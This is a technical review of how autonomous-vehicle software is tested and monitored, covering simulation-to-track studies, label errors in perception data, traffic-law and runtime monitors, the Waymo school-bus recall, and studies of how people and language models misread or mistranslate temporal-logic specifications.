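Antonante and colleagues suggest adding an "unknown failure mode" to each module. A program can then report, for example, that something is wrong with the camera without identifying the fault. This works only if one of the tests reacts to the problem, and a method that learns from labeled data also needs examples of the problem.

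CPSDebug doesn't need a list of faults, because it treats any signal that violates the mined rules as suspicious. But it can identify only logged signals, and hardware is sometimes hard to instrument. For example, a broken sensor bracket would show up as strange position readings, which the engineer would have to trace back to the bracket.

### When a learned component fails without a fault

A neural network can misread an image even when its code and hardware work perfectly, and there may be no single weight or line of code to correct. Antonante and colleagues therefore count any departure from the intended function as a fault, including a wrong output for an image unlike those in the training data. Their methods need only a module's outputs, so they can identify a faulty network the same way they identify a faulty radar.

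The definition also matters in the method of Bozzano and colleagues, which assumes that the property holds whenever no component is faulty. If the system can violate the property without a faulty component, the method returns an empty diagnosis. To get a useful answer, an engineer has to list a wrong distance estimate from the network as a possible fault.

Such a diagnosis identifies which component to work on but not how to repair it. Extra training on images from the place where TaxiNet failed made the network worse. Diagnosis by component also requires outputs with a known meaning between the sensors and the brakes. InterFuser provides the estimated positions of other vehicles and a distance that it considers safe to drive. A single network that turns images directly into steering commands has no such outputs, so a monitor could trace a failure only to the network as a whole.

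## Evidence from test tracks, recorded data and vehicles in operation

Most of the failures described so far happened in simulators. Engineers have to test a real vehicle in the same situations to find out whether it fails too, and a closed track is the safest place to do so.

### Repeating simulated failures on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a Lincoln saloon controlled by a 2019 version of Apollo. The car had to turn right at an intersection while a pedestrian stepped into the road, hesitated and walked on. The property was

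G (d > 2.5)

where d is the distance in metres from the centre of the car to the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so the limit leaves little room.

A Scenic program varied how long the pedestrian waited before starting to cross, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The researchers ran 1,294 simulations on a digital copy of the test site, and about 2% violated the property. For the track tests, they picked two cases that had failed (F1 and F2), three that had passed but lay close to failures (M1 to M3), and two that lay among other safe cases (S1 and S2). A motor pulled a dummy pedestrian across the road.

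| Test case | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Smallest distances on the track (m) | Track runs that violated the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06 to 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 1.58 to 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20 to 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40 to 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94 to 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79 to 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36 to 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

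The cases that had failed in simulation failed again in five of eight track runs (62.5%), and the car hit the dummy in one of those five. The cases that had passed in simulation passed again in 14 of 15 runs (93.3%). If the simulation and track results were unrelated, the chance that at least five of the six track failures would occur in the first group's eight runs would be below 1%. This calculation treats the 23 runs as independent, although they come from only seven cases. The percentages are also imprecise, since five failures in eight runs are consistent with any long-run failure rate between about 24% and 91%.

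The 93.3% also doesn't measure how many real failures the simulator would miss. The researchers tried only five of the more than 1,200 cases that had passed in simulation, so they could easily have overlooked a group of situations in which only the real car fails. The time needed on the track limits how many such tests researchers can run. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs.

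Robustness transferred from simulation to the track less well than the verdicts did. M3 had a larger distance in simulation than S1, yet on the track the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy in one run of M3. Measuring from the centre of the car also distorted the ranking of the track runs. The smallest distance was 2.06 metres in the run where the car hit the dummy, but only 1.58 metres in a run of F2 where it didn't. In that run of F2, the dummy must have been beside the car instead of in front of it.

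### Why the track and the simulator disagreed

Some of the differences came from the test equipment. The dummy could not start automatically, so a person started it when a countdown ended. Other possible reasons are that the simulator modelled the car's movement or its sensor data inaccurately, or that Apollo ran at a different speed on the car's computer.

To separate the effects of the equipment from those of the simulator, Fremont and colleagues simulated each of four track runs five more times, using the actual timings from the track. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the largest deviation between two paths in space or time. A one-metre deviation at a single point counts as 1, as does a one-second delay. The distance between track and simulation was 5 to 11, while the average distance among the repeated simulations was about 1 to 4. Variation between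 simulations therefore explains only part of the disagreement. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) makes the same distinction and reserves the term "reality gap" for differences between simulated and real behaviour.

A guarantee proved in simulation would carry over to the road only if the deviation were smaller, roughly, than the robustness of the simulated run. The largest robustness among the seven simulated cases was 3.45 metres, so a deviation of 5 or more is too large for the guarantee to carry over in any of them.

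The researchers also replayed the six unsafe track runs to look for causes. Before the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, its planner alternated between yielding and overtaking. The researchers call these causes hypotheses, and they did not repeat the runs with the suspected component replaced.

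### Errors in both directions

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did make such a replacement, with a small model car on indoor tracks. They tested a neural network that turns camera images directly into driving commands and a modular program that detects obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a path around them.

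The researchers tested each program in a simulator, on the real track and in two combinations of these. In one, the real car moved around the track but received only simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the car used its real sensors and a computer added virtual obstacles to the sensor data. The table gives the number of failed runs, in which the car hit an obstacle or left the road.

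| Program and course | Real track | Simulator | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| camera network, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| modular program, obstacles at a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| modular program, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

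A falsification program that searched this simulator would have reported failures of the camera network that don't happen on the real track. It would also have missed the network's real failures in the unfamiliar room.

To find the cause of the modular program's failures, the researchers gave its planner the true obstacle positions. The program then completed all eight real runs, so perception errors had caused the four failures. These errors had not appeared in simulation because the simulated sensor data were too clean. The simulated car also turned left more tightly than the real one, with a radius of about 1 metre instead of 1.8 metres. This difference mattered less, because with the true obstacle positions the simulated path stayed within 0.25 metres of the real one, down from 1.37 metres.

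Mixed reality matched the real results in every row, but the numbers are small, and a model car indoors is not exposed to rain, glare or traffic. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports similar problems with full-sized vehicles. Participants named lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour among the effects that are costly or difficult to simulate. A simulator that renders shadows poorly could miss a failure like TaxiNet's or produce one that would not occur in reality.

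### Missing objects in labelled recordings

Recordings of real driving avoid the reality gap, but they contain only what the sensors measured. To establish what was there, companies pay people to label the objects in the data, then use these labels to train and test perception software. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) reports that labels from leading commercial vendors omitted cars, trucks and motorcycles, some close to the recording vehicle.

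Engineers had already written rules to catch such errors, for example that a detected object should not appear and disappear rapidly. Kang and colleagues' program, Fixy, learns its criteria from existing labels instead. An engineer names some quantities, such as an object's volume and speed, and Fixy estimates how likely each value is. When a neural network detects objects that nobody labelled, Fixy ranks them by plausibility.

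Suppose the network detects a truck in two successive frames, with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres and a speed of 2 metres per second. If Fixy assigns these values likelihoods of 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, the score is the average of their logarithms:

(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17

A detection with an unlikely volume or speed gets a lower score, because it is more likely to be a mistake by the network than an object that people overlooked. Fixy reverses the ranking to find the network's mistakes.

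Kang and colleagues checked the ten highest-ranked candidates themselves, by hand. In a public dataset from Lyft, 69% of the candidates were real omissions, compared with at most 39% for a hand-written rule. In their own organization's data, the gap was much smaller, 76% against 71%.

A full audit of one 15-second scene, the only scene used to measure what Fixy missed, found 24 unlabelled objects. Fixy had ranked 18 of them among its top ten for each type of object. Fixy also found a motorcycle, visible for less than a second, that the organization's first audit had overlooked.

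Of the ten candidates Fixy ranked highest in each of five Lyft scenes, 82% were real network errors that the hand-written rules had not caught. The network had assigned some of these errors a confidence of up to 95%, so a monitor that relies on confidence would have accepted them. Kang and colleagues did not measure how many of the network's errors Fixy missed.

Label errors can also mislead anyone who tests a monitor. If the labels omit a truck that the perception software detected correctly, the test will count the detection as false.

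### Traffic law on recorded roads

In *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (*Nature Communications*), Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) checked recordings of ordinary traffic against Chinese traffic law. Their monitor covered six articles of the law, and they ran it on about 85,000 trajectories from highways and intersections.

On the highways, 95% of the vehicles checked for speed and 84% of those checked for following distance broke the law. The law's requirements include a minimum speed of 100 kilometres per hour in some lanes and a minimum gap of 50 metres. The roads were congested, so few drivers could comply. One vehicle was travelling at 55.5 kilometres per hour with a gap of 19.7 metres. The monitor applied the formula correctly, but the violations it reported don't show that the drivers were at fault. The rule would need an environment assumption, such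 as free-flowing traffic, to be useful for diagnosis.

Other articles of the traffic law are vague, and Yu and colleagues used the recordings to set the missing limits. The law forbids driving on the line between two lanes, but a car has to cross the line to change lanes. In 99% of the complete lane changes they measured, the vehicle spent at most six seconds on the line, so they made that the limit. This is specification mining with a one-parameter template, and it assumes that most drivers obey the law.

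A driver who changes lanes must also not impede others. Yu and colleagues treated the vehicle behind in the new lane as impeded if it slowed by more than 0.7 metres per second squared or strayed from its usual position in the lane. This happened in 33 of 767 lane changes. They then looked for a minimum distance that would separate these cases from the rest, and arrived at

13.6 − 3.4 · Δv metres

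where Δv is the speed of the car changing lanes minus the speed of the car behind, in metres per second. At equal speeds the required distance is 13.6 metres, and if the car behind is 5 metres per second faster, it is 30.6 metres. (The formula applies for Δv between −10.7 and 4.)

With this threshold, the monitor missed 8 violations and wrongly flagged 160 lane changes. The researchers' error rates are consistent with the 33 clear cases being the violations. If so, 25 of the 185 flags were correct, or about one in seven. The researchers themselves argue that a monitor for law enforcement should avoid false accusations.

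The error rates only compare the distance rule with a calculation based on the rear vehicle's movements; no police officer or driver judged any of these cases. The rear driver might have slowed for a reason other than the lane change, or tolerated a dangerous lane change without braking. Yu and colleagues also used the same recordings to choose the thresholds and count violations, so the counts do not test the thresholds on new data.

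The monitor also ran in a commercial self-driving vehicle, where it was tested on three typical violations on a highway. Each check took about 1.3 milliseconds. Three selected situations can show that the monitor works on real hardware, but not how often it errs.

### Live monitoring on the road and in the air

In a longer test, reported in *SENTIL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) placed a Raspberry Pi, a computer that costs about $55, in the boot of an autonomous vehicle that drove 87 kilometres on public roads in two hours. Sensor data arrived 85 times a second, which left the monitor 11.76 milliseconds to check 60 formulas in each round. The slowest of the 612,000 rounds took 11.09 milliseconds, so the monitor met every deadline.

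SENTIL can also check rules that include a probability, such as "the distance is at least 5 metres with a probability of at least 99%". Engineers first compare sensor readings with true values to learn how large the errors usually are. For each new reading, the program then draws many possible true values and counts how many meet the distance requirement. Suppose the sensor reads 5.4 metres and its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The true distance is then at least 5 metres with a probability of about 91%, so the reading violates the rule, though it would satisfy one without the 99% requirement. If the sensor's errors are larger in rain than they were during calibration, the 91% will be too high.

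The monitor reported 23 violations, about one every 4 kilometres. In three of them, the estimated probability of avoiding a collision fell below its limit as the vehicle merged into dense traffic. In their account of the drive, Quansah and Bonnah do not say what the other 20 were, whether anyone confirmed them, or whether the monitor missed any violations. The drive is good evidence that a cheap computer can check 60 formulas in time, but it provides almost no information about the monitor's accuracy.

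To estimate how many violations the monitor missed, people would have to review parts of the drive that it did not flag. Two hours contain 720 ten-second stretches. If reviewers checked 300 of these at random and found no missed violations, they could be 95% confident that the rest contained at most five.

Aircraft monitors check similar rules. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, describe R2U2, a monitor first designed for NASA's Swift, an electric experimental aircraft with a wingspan of 13 feet (about 4 metres). One of its rules is that the aircraft must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a take-off command:

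G (take-off command → F[0,40] altitude ≥ 600)

The paper sorts properties into five levels, from a single sensor to the whole operation. At a low level, the accelerations measured over a second should add up to the change in measured speed. A monitor can check this in flight without knowing the true speed, although it would miss an error that affects both measurements consistently. At the highest level, the aircraft must begin a safe landing within 30 seconds if an emergency helicopter enters the airspace. The paper surveys properties and the languages for writing them, but does not measure how many faults the monitors detect or miss in flight.

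### Why logs of careful driving contain few failures

Recording more driving may not yield enough failures if a safety driver supervises the vehicle, because the driver prevents some of the failures the software would have produced by itself. Suppose the software would come too close to another car once every 1,000 kilometres, and the safety driver takes over in time in 19 of 20 cases. The log will then contain one violation every 20,000 kilometres.

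A monitor that checks only the distance will count the other 19 cases as successes. A mining program trained on them may classify the conditions just before a takeover as safe. Marking every takeover as a failure would also be wrong, because safety drivers sometimes take over as a precaution. Engineers can simulate what would have happened without the takeover, but the result depends on how well the simulator predicts the behaviour of the car and everyone around it.

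Cautious operation has a similar effect. If a company keeps its cars off the road in heavy rain, the logs will contain no failures in heavy rain, even if the software would handle it badly. A car that always leaves long gaps rarely has to brake in an emergency. The Waymo recordings used to test certified monitors, for example, contained no violation of the rule about space in front.

### Waymo and the school buses

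In the United States, a car must not pass a stopped school bus while the bus's red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. The rule is easy to write as a formula:

G ¬(signals on ∧ car passes the bus)

Robotaxis operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, broke this rule repeatedly, and people outside the company documented the violations. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the road-safety regulator NHTSA opened its first inquiry in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) describes how cameras on school buses in Austin recorded violations, which the school district reported to the police. The public accounts do not include what Waymo's own monitors recorded, so it is unclear whether the monitors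 missed anything.

Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software on all affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, and it filed a formal recall on 10 December. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports Waymo's statements that the update had "meaningfully improved" the cars' behaviour and that none of the incidents involved a collision.

By late January 2026 the Austin district had counted 23 violations, up from at least 19 when Waymo announced the recall, and Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator's finding that "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the fix.

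This finding shows that incidents continued after the fix, but not whether they became less frequent. Bot Mutiny notes that the total number of incidents is hidden, and the two periods may differ in length. Suppose the count covers six months before the fix and twelve months after it. For every 100 incidents, 55 after the fix would mean a fall from 7.5 to 4.6 a month, while 90 would mean a rise from 1.7 to 7.5. The number of vehicles and their encounters with school buses may also have changed.

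An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows how hard it can be to assign a cause. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarizes the preliminary findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

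A diagnosis confined to the car's software would leave out the assistant's wrong answer. A monitor that took its value for "signals on" from that answer would pass the run, while one connected to the bus's own signals would report a violation. The reports do not include information on whether a similar exchange preceded any of the other incidents.

Waymo responded to the new inquiry by saying it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The inquiry is still open, and NHTSA has not decided whether the fix was adequate. A lack of citations is weaker evidence than a lack of violations, because police can issue a citation only after someone notices and reports a violation. School districts in both cities had also asked Waymo not to operate while children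 travel to and from school. If a company agreed to such a request, its violations would fall even if its software had not improved.

Checking individual encounters against a record of the bus's signals that doesn't come from the car would be more informative. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 independent encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the cars fail in fewer than one in 1,000. Blad reports that Waymo's chief safety officer told a local news station that its cars handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week, so a test of this size should be possible within weeks.

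## Studies of whether people and language models get formal properties right

A monitor checks the formula as written, even if the engineer meant something else. Suppose that whenever the gap d between a car and the car ahead falls below 5 metres, it must return to at least 5 metres within two seconds. The correct formula is G (d < 5 → F[0,2] d ≥ 5). If the engineer forgets the G, the formula applies only to the first moment of the run. A car that starts with a gap of 10 metres then satisfies it, even if it hits the car ahead half a minute later.

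Mined rules can be wrong too, but researchers often recommend them by arguing that a person can read them and reject the bad ones. Nesterini and colleagues, for example, criticize earlier monitors for using decision trees with hundreds of nodes, and chose STL because they consider it unambiguous and understandable. Few researchers have tested such claims. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers that presented temporal logic as a way to make systems interpretable, and found that none had tested this on people other than their own authors.

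### Judging what a formula permits

Siu and colleagues ran such a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each question showed the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and an STL specification that restricted the blue team's moves. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game for blue, whether some satisfying plan would lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

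Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants were usually right about valid specifications, but they were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stop checking once they find one winning plan. They found a similar bias when they reanalysed data from an earlier study of temporal logic.

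Some participants saw specifications sometimes as formulas and sometimes as indented English text or decision trees. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with the score (0.28), and participants who had it were as confident about their wrong answers as about their right ones. Engineers checking rules for their own vehicle might do better, because the game was new to all the participants and a wrong answer cost them less than a dollar.

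In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve accuracy by making people draw example runs. Two groups had to draw three winning runs that satisfied the specification before answering "valid", or one losing run that satisfied it before answering "invalid". Only one of these groups received automatic feedback on whether its runs satisfied the specification. A control group drew nothing.

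| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| no drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. With only 13 to 15 people per group after exclusions, the results are compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of about 16 percentage points from drawing with feedback. The overall average of 65% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 45%, because this test had two possible answers instead of three.

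The drawings help explain the errors. Without feedback, 34% of the runs people drew violated the specification. But when a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied it. They understood the formula well enough to find winning runs but missed the losing ones.

### Typical mistakes in reading and writing

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied smaller tasks in LTL, the logic of true and false states. In the later survey rounds, students gave wrong English descriptions of about a quarter of the formulas, and 47% of the formulas they wrote from English were wrong. Researchers who had used LTL before got 15% of the descriptions and 28% of the formulas wrong.

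The most common mistake in writing properties was leaving out "always", as in the two-second recovery example. When reading properties, many people misunderstood "until". Half of the students in one round and 9 of 11 in another wrongly believed that "x until y" can hold even if y never happens.

The correct formula for a red light that stays on until it goes off is red U ¬red. A common wrong formula was (G red) U (¬red), which requires a light that starts on to stay on forever before it goes off. A light that is off at the start satisfies this formula, so Greenman and colleagues aren't quite right to call it unsatisfiable.

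Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later tested more groups (*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*). The table shows the share of wrong answers in three of these groups.

| Group | Does this trace satisfy the formula? | Describe the formula | Write a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 researchers, mostly at a symposium on temporal logic | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 18 students after lectures and exercises | 3% | 16% | 25% |
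| 31 students assigned only a textbook reading | 27% | 48% | 66% |

The groups did not all answer the same questions, so small differences between rows mean little. But in every group, people made the fewest mistakes with individual traces and the most when writing formulas.

### How readable mined formulas are

Nesterini and colleagues mined formulas with at most seven operators and predicates, while the specifications in the capture-the-flag test had 17 to 49 symbols. The shorter formulas look easier, although Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of length or nesting in their test.

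The formula mined for the traffic-cone task in simulation shows that a short formula can be hard to read. It contains a condition that is always true, and readers must simplify it to see that the rest is a size threshold on a single frame. An engineer who doesn't simplify the formula may think the redundant condition affects the monitor's warnings.

Some people in the 2022 study thought that "eventually always red" forbids the light from flickering before it stays on. The black-pixel rule from the lead-follower task, F[321,∞) G (black pixels < 37.6), has the same form, so an engineer with this misunderstanding would think it forbids the pixel count from returning to 37.6 or higher after first dropping below it.

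The complete monitor also combines ten formulas by adding their robustness values. When the formulas give conflicting results, even a person who understands all ten must calculate the sum to predict the verdict. The formulas may still help an engineer notice an implausible signal or threshold, but their length alone doesn't show that people can predict what the monitor will do.

### Rules that hold because nothing happened

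The rule "if a pedestrian appears, brake within two seconds" can be written as

G (pedestrian → F[0,2] brake)

Every run without a pedestrian satisfies the rule "if a pedestrian appears, the car brakes", even if the brakes don't work, because an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. Suppose a pedestrian appears in 10 of 1,000 runs and the car fails to brake in 4 of those 10. The rule holds in 99.6% of all runs, although the car failed in 40% of the runs with a pedestrian.

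Vacuous satisfaction is also a problem for mining programs. The 990 runs without a pedestrian satisfy "if a pedestrian appears, accelerate" too, so a program given only those runs has no basis for choosing between the two rules.

Robustness can make the problem harder to notice. If the rule applies when a pedestrian is less than 20 metres away, and the nearest one never comes closer than 60 metres, the run has a large positive robustness of at least 40, regardless of how the brakes behave. A guided search for low robustness partly corrects for this because it tends to move the pedestrian closer.

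### Translating English into formulas

Language models can now draft formulas from English, as in the generation of traffic scenarios. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to write STL, so that companies need not send confidential requirements to an outside provider. The model passes calculations to separate programs. For example, a requirement to be above 10,000 feet at 200 knots or more within half an hour becomes

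F[0,1800] (altitude > 3048 ∧ speed ≥ 102.89)

with times in seconds, altitude in metres and speed in metres per second. Ye and colleagues report better results than earlier systems in both automatic scoring and human checks.

Ye and colleagues' automatic score compares the structure of the generated formula with that of a reference formula. It ignores the order of conditions joined by "and" or "or", and allows small numerical differences. But it can mark a correct answer as wrong, since formulas such as G (a ∧ b) and G a ∧ G b have the same meaning but different structures. They therefore added human checks.

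A match is also limited evidence because, for most of the test data, a template fixed the reference formula first and a language model then wrote an English requirement to fit it. Engineers work in the opposite direction, starting from an intention that may be vague or incomplete. About 200 additional requirements, written by people without the templates, are a closer test of that task.

*LTLGuard* (2026) avoids the problem with structure by accepting any formula that is logically equivalent to the reference. Without the system's additional components, the best of four small language models wrote valid syntax for 95.7% of the requirements, but only 68.5% of its formulas had the expected meaning. A syntax check alone would have missed the mismatch in more than a quarter of the answers. Some of these mismatches may be reasonable readings of the English, since *LTLGuard* lists ambiguous requirements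 for which the generated formula differed from the expected one.

Reference formulas can be wrong. In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) audited four datasets used to test translation into LTL. They removed 18 pairs because the reference formula was incorrect, was always true or always false, or changed its meaning on finite traces. In one dataset, 76 of the 100 test examples also appeared in the training data.

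They also found ambiguous instructions, such as one that tells a robot to go first to A, then to B and stay there. If the robot visits B, then A, then returns to B for good, the reference accepts the run, but a stricter reader would say that the robot did not go to A first. A translation system can learn the interpretation used in the dataset from training examples and score well on such cases without understanding the requirement any better.

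Saha and colleagues' system uses several language models to write formulas and turns each formula into a state machine. It compares these machines to find traces that satisfy one formula but violate another. A language model then checks these traces against the English text, and the system revises the formulas accordingly. On datasets without the ambiguous examples, it scored 8 to 18 percentage points higher than the best earlier system. Part of this margin may come from removing examples whose pattern the earlier system had learned.

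Real laws were harder to translate into formulas. Four language models produced formulas with the same meaning for 86.7% of the short requirements in an older dataset, but for only 25% of the sections of the Virginia driving code, which average 273 words. These laws had no reference formulas, so the researchers checked a condition that every correct formula must meet. The system's formulas met it for 89 of 106 laws, or 84%. Wrong formulas can also meet this condition, so at most 84% were correct.

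A requirement can be wrong even when its translation into a formula is perfect. The Chinese highway rule on following distance was easy to formalize, but most drivers could not comply with it in congested traffic. Comparing a translation with a reference formula can't detect this problem, because the reference contains the same requirement.

### Catching mistakes before a monitor enforces them

Siu and colleagues recommend showing example runs alongside each formula. The drawing experiment suggests that a program should choose the examples, since people tend to think of runs that confirm their first answer. Hurley and colleagues propose, but have not yet tested, showing runs that barely satisfy the formula. For the mined rule "always at least 4 metres", the smallest gap in such a run might be 4.01 metres, and an engineer who requires 5 metres would immediately see the mistake.

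Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, describe a tool called PICK that uses examples to choose between formulas. Suppose a red light must be on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. Two candidate formulas are:

- r ∧ F (G ¬r)
- ¬r U (r ∧ X (G ¬r))

Of the two candidate formulas, only the first accepts the trace "on, on, then off forever". A person who understands the requirement can reject this trace, and so eliminate the first candidate, without reading either formula.

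In a user study, people with almost no knowledge of LTL classified traces in this way. They needed a median of 8 classifications with three candidate formulas, 10 with seven and 13 with nine. This is a manageable amount of work, but the counts don't measure how often people chose the right formula. If a person misjudges 5% of traces independently, the chance of getting ten in a row right is about 60%. A tool therefore needs to tolerate some wrong answers or ask again. If the person's answers rule out every candidate, PICK reports a problem instead of choosing one.

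Restricted grammars prevent some mistakes. An engineer might fill in "whenever A happens, B must follow within T seconds", and a program would produce G (A → F[0,T] B), so the engineer could not forget the "always" or misuse "until". However, some requirements won't fit any available pattern. Wording also matters, as Greenman and colleagues found when students misunderstood "after" as the name of the operator X. Their data suggest that the new name "next_state" works better. None of these user studies compared a restricted grammar with full temporal logic.

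Automatic checks can find formulas that no run satisfies or that every run satisfies. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) gives a method for checking whether a set of STL requirements with time limits is consistent. The method can also detect a formula that is always true by checking that no run satisfies its negation. But a program can detect that "the object's size is at least zero" is redundant only if it is given the fact that sizes can't be negative. A consistency check would also accept the faulty formula for the red light unless the engineer added that the light is on at the start.

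To detect vacuous satisfaction, a program replaces the required response with "false" and evaluates the formula again. The pedestrian rule becomes G (pedestrian → false), which means no pedestrian ever appears. If a run satisfies this version, it satisfied the original rule vacuously.

Engineers can then count only the runs that tested the rule. Suppose the rule held in all of 1,000 independent runs, but a pedestrian appeared in only 10. Only those 10 runs are evidence about braking, and they show with 95% confidence that the car fails to brake less than 26% of the time when a pedestrian appears. Counting all 1,000 runs would give a misleading limit of 0.3%.
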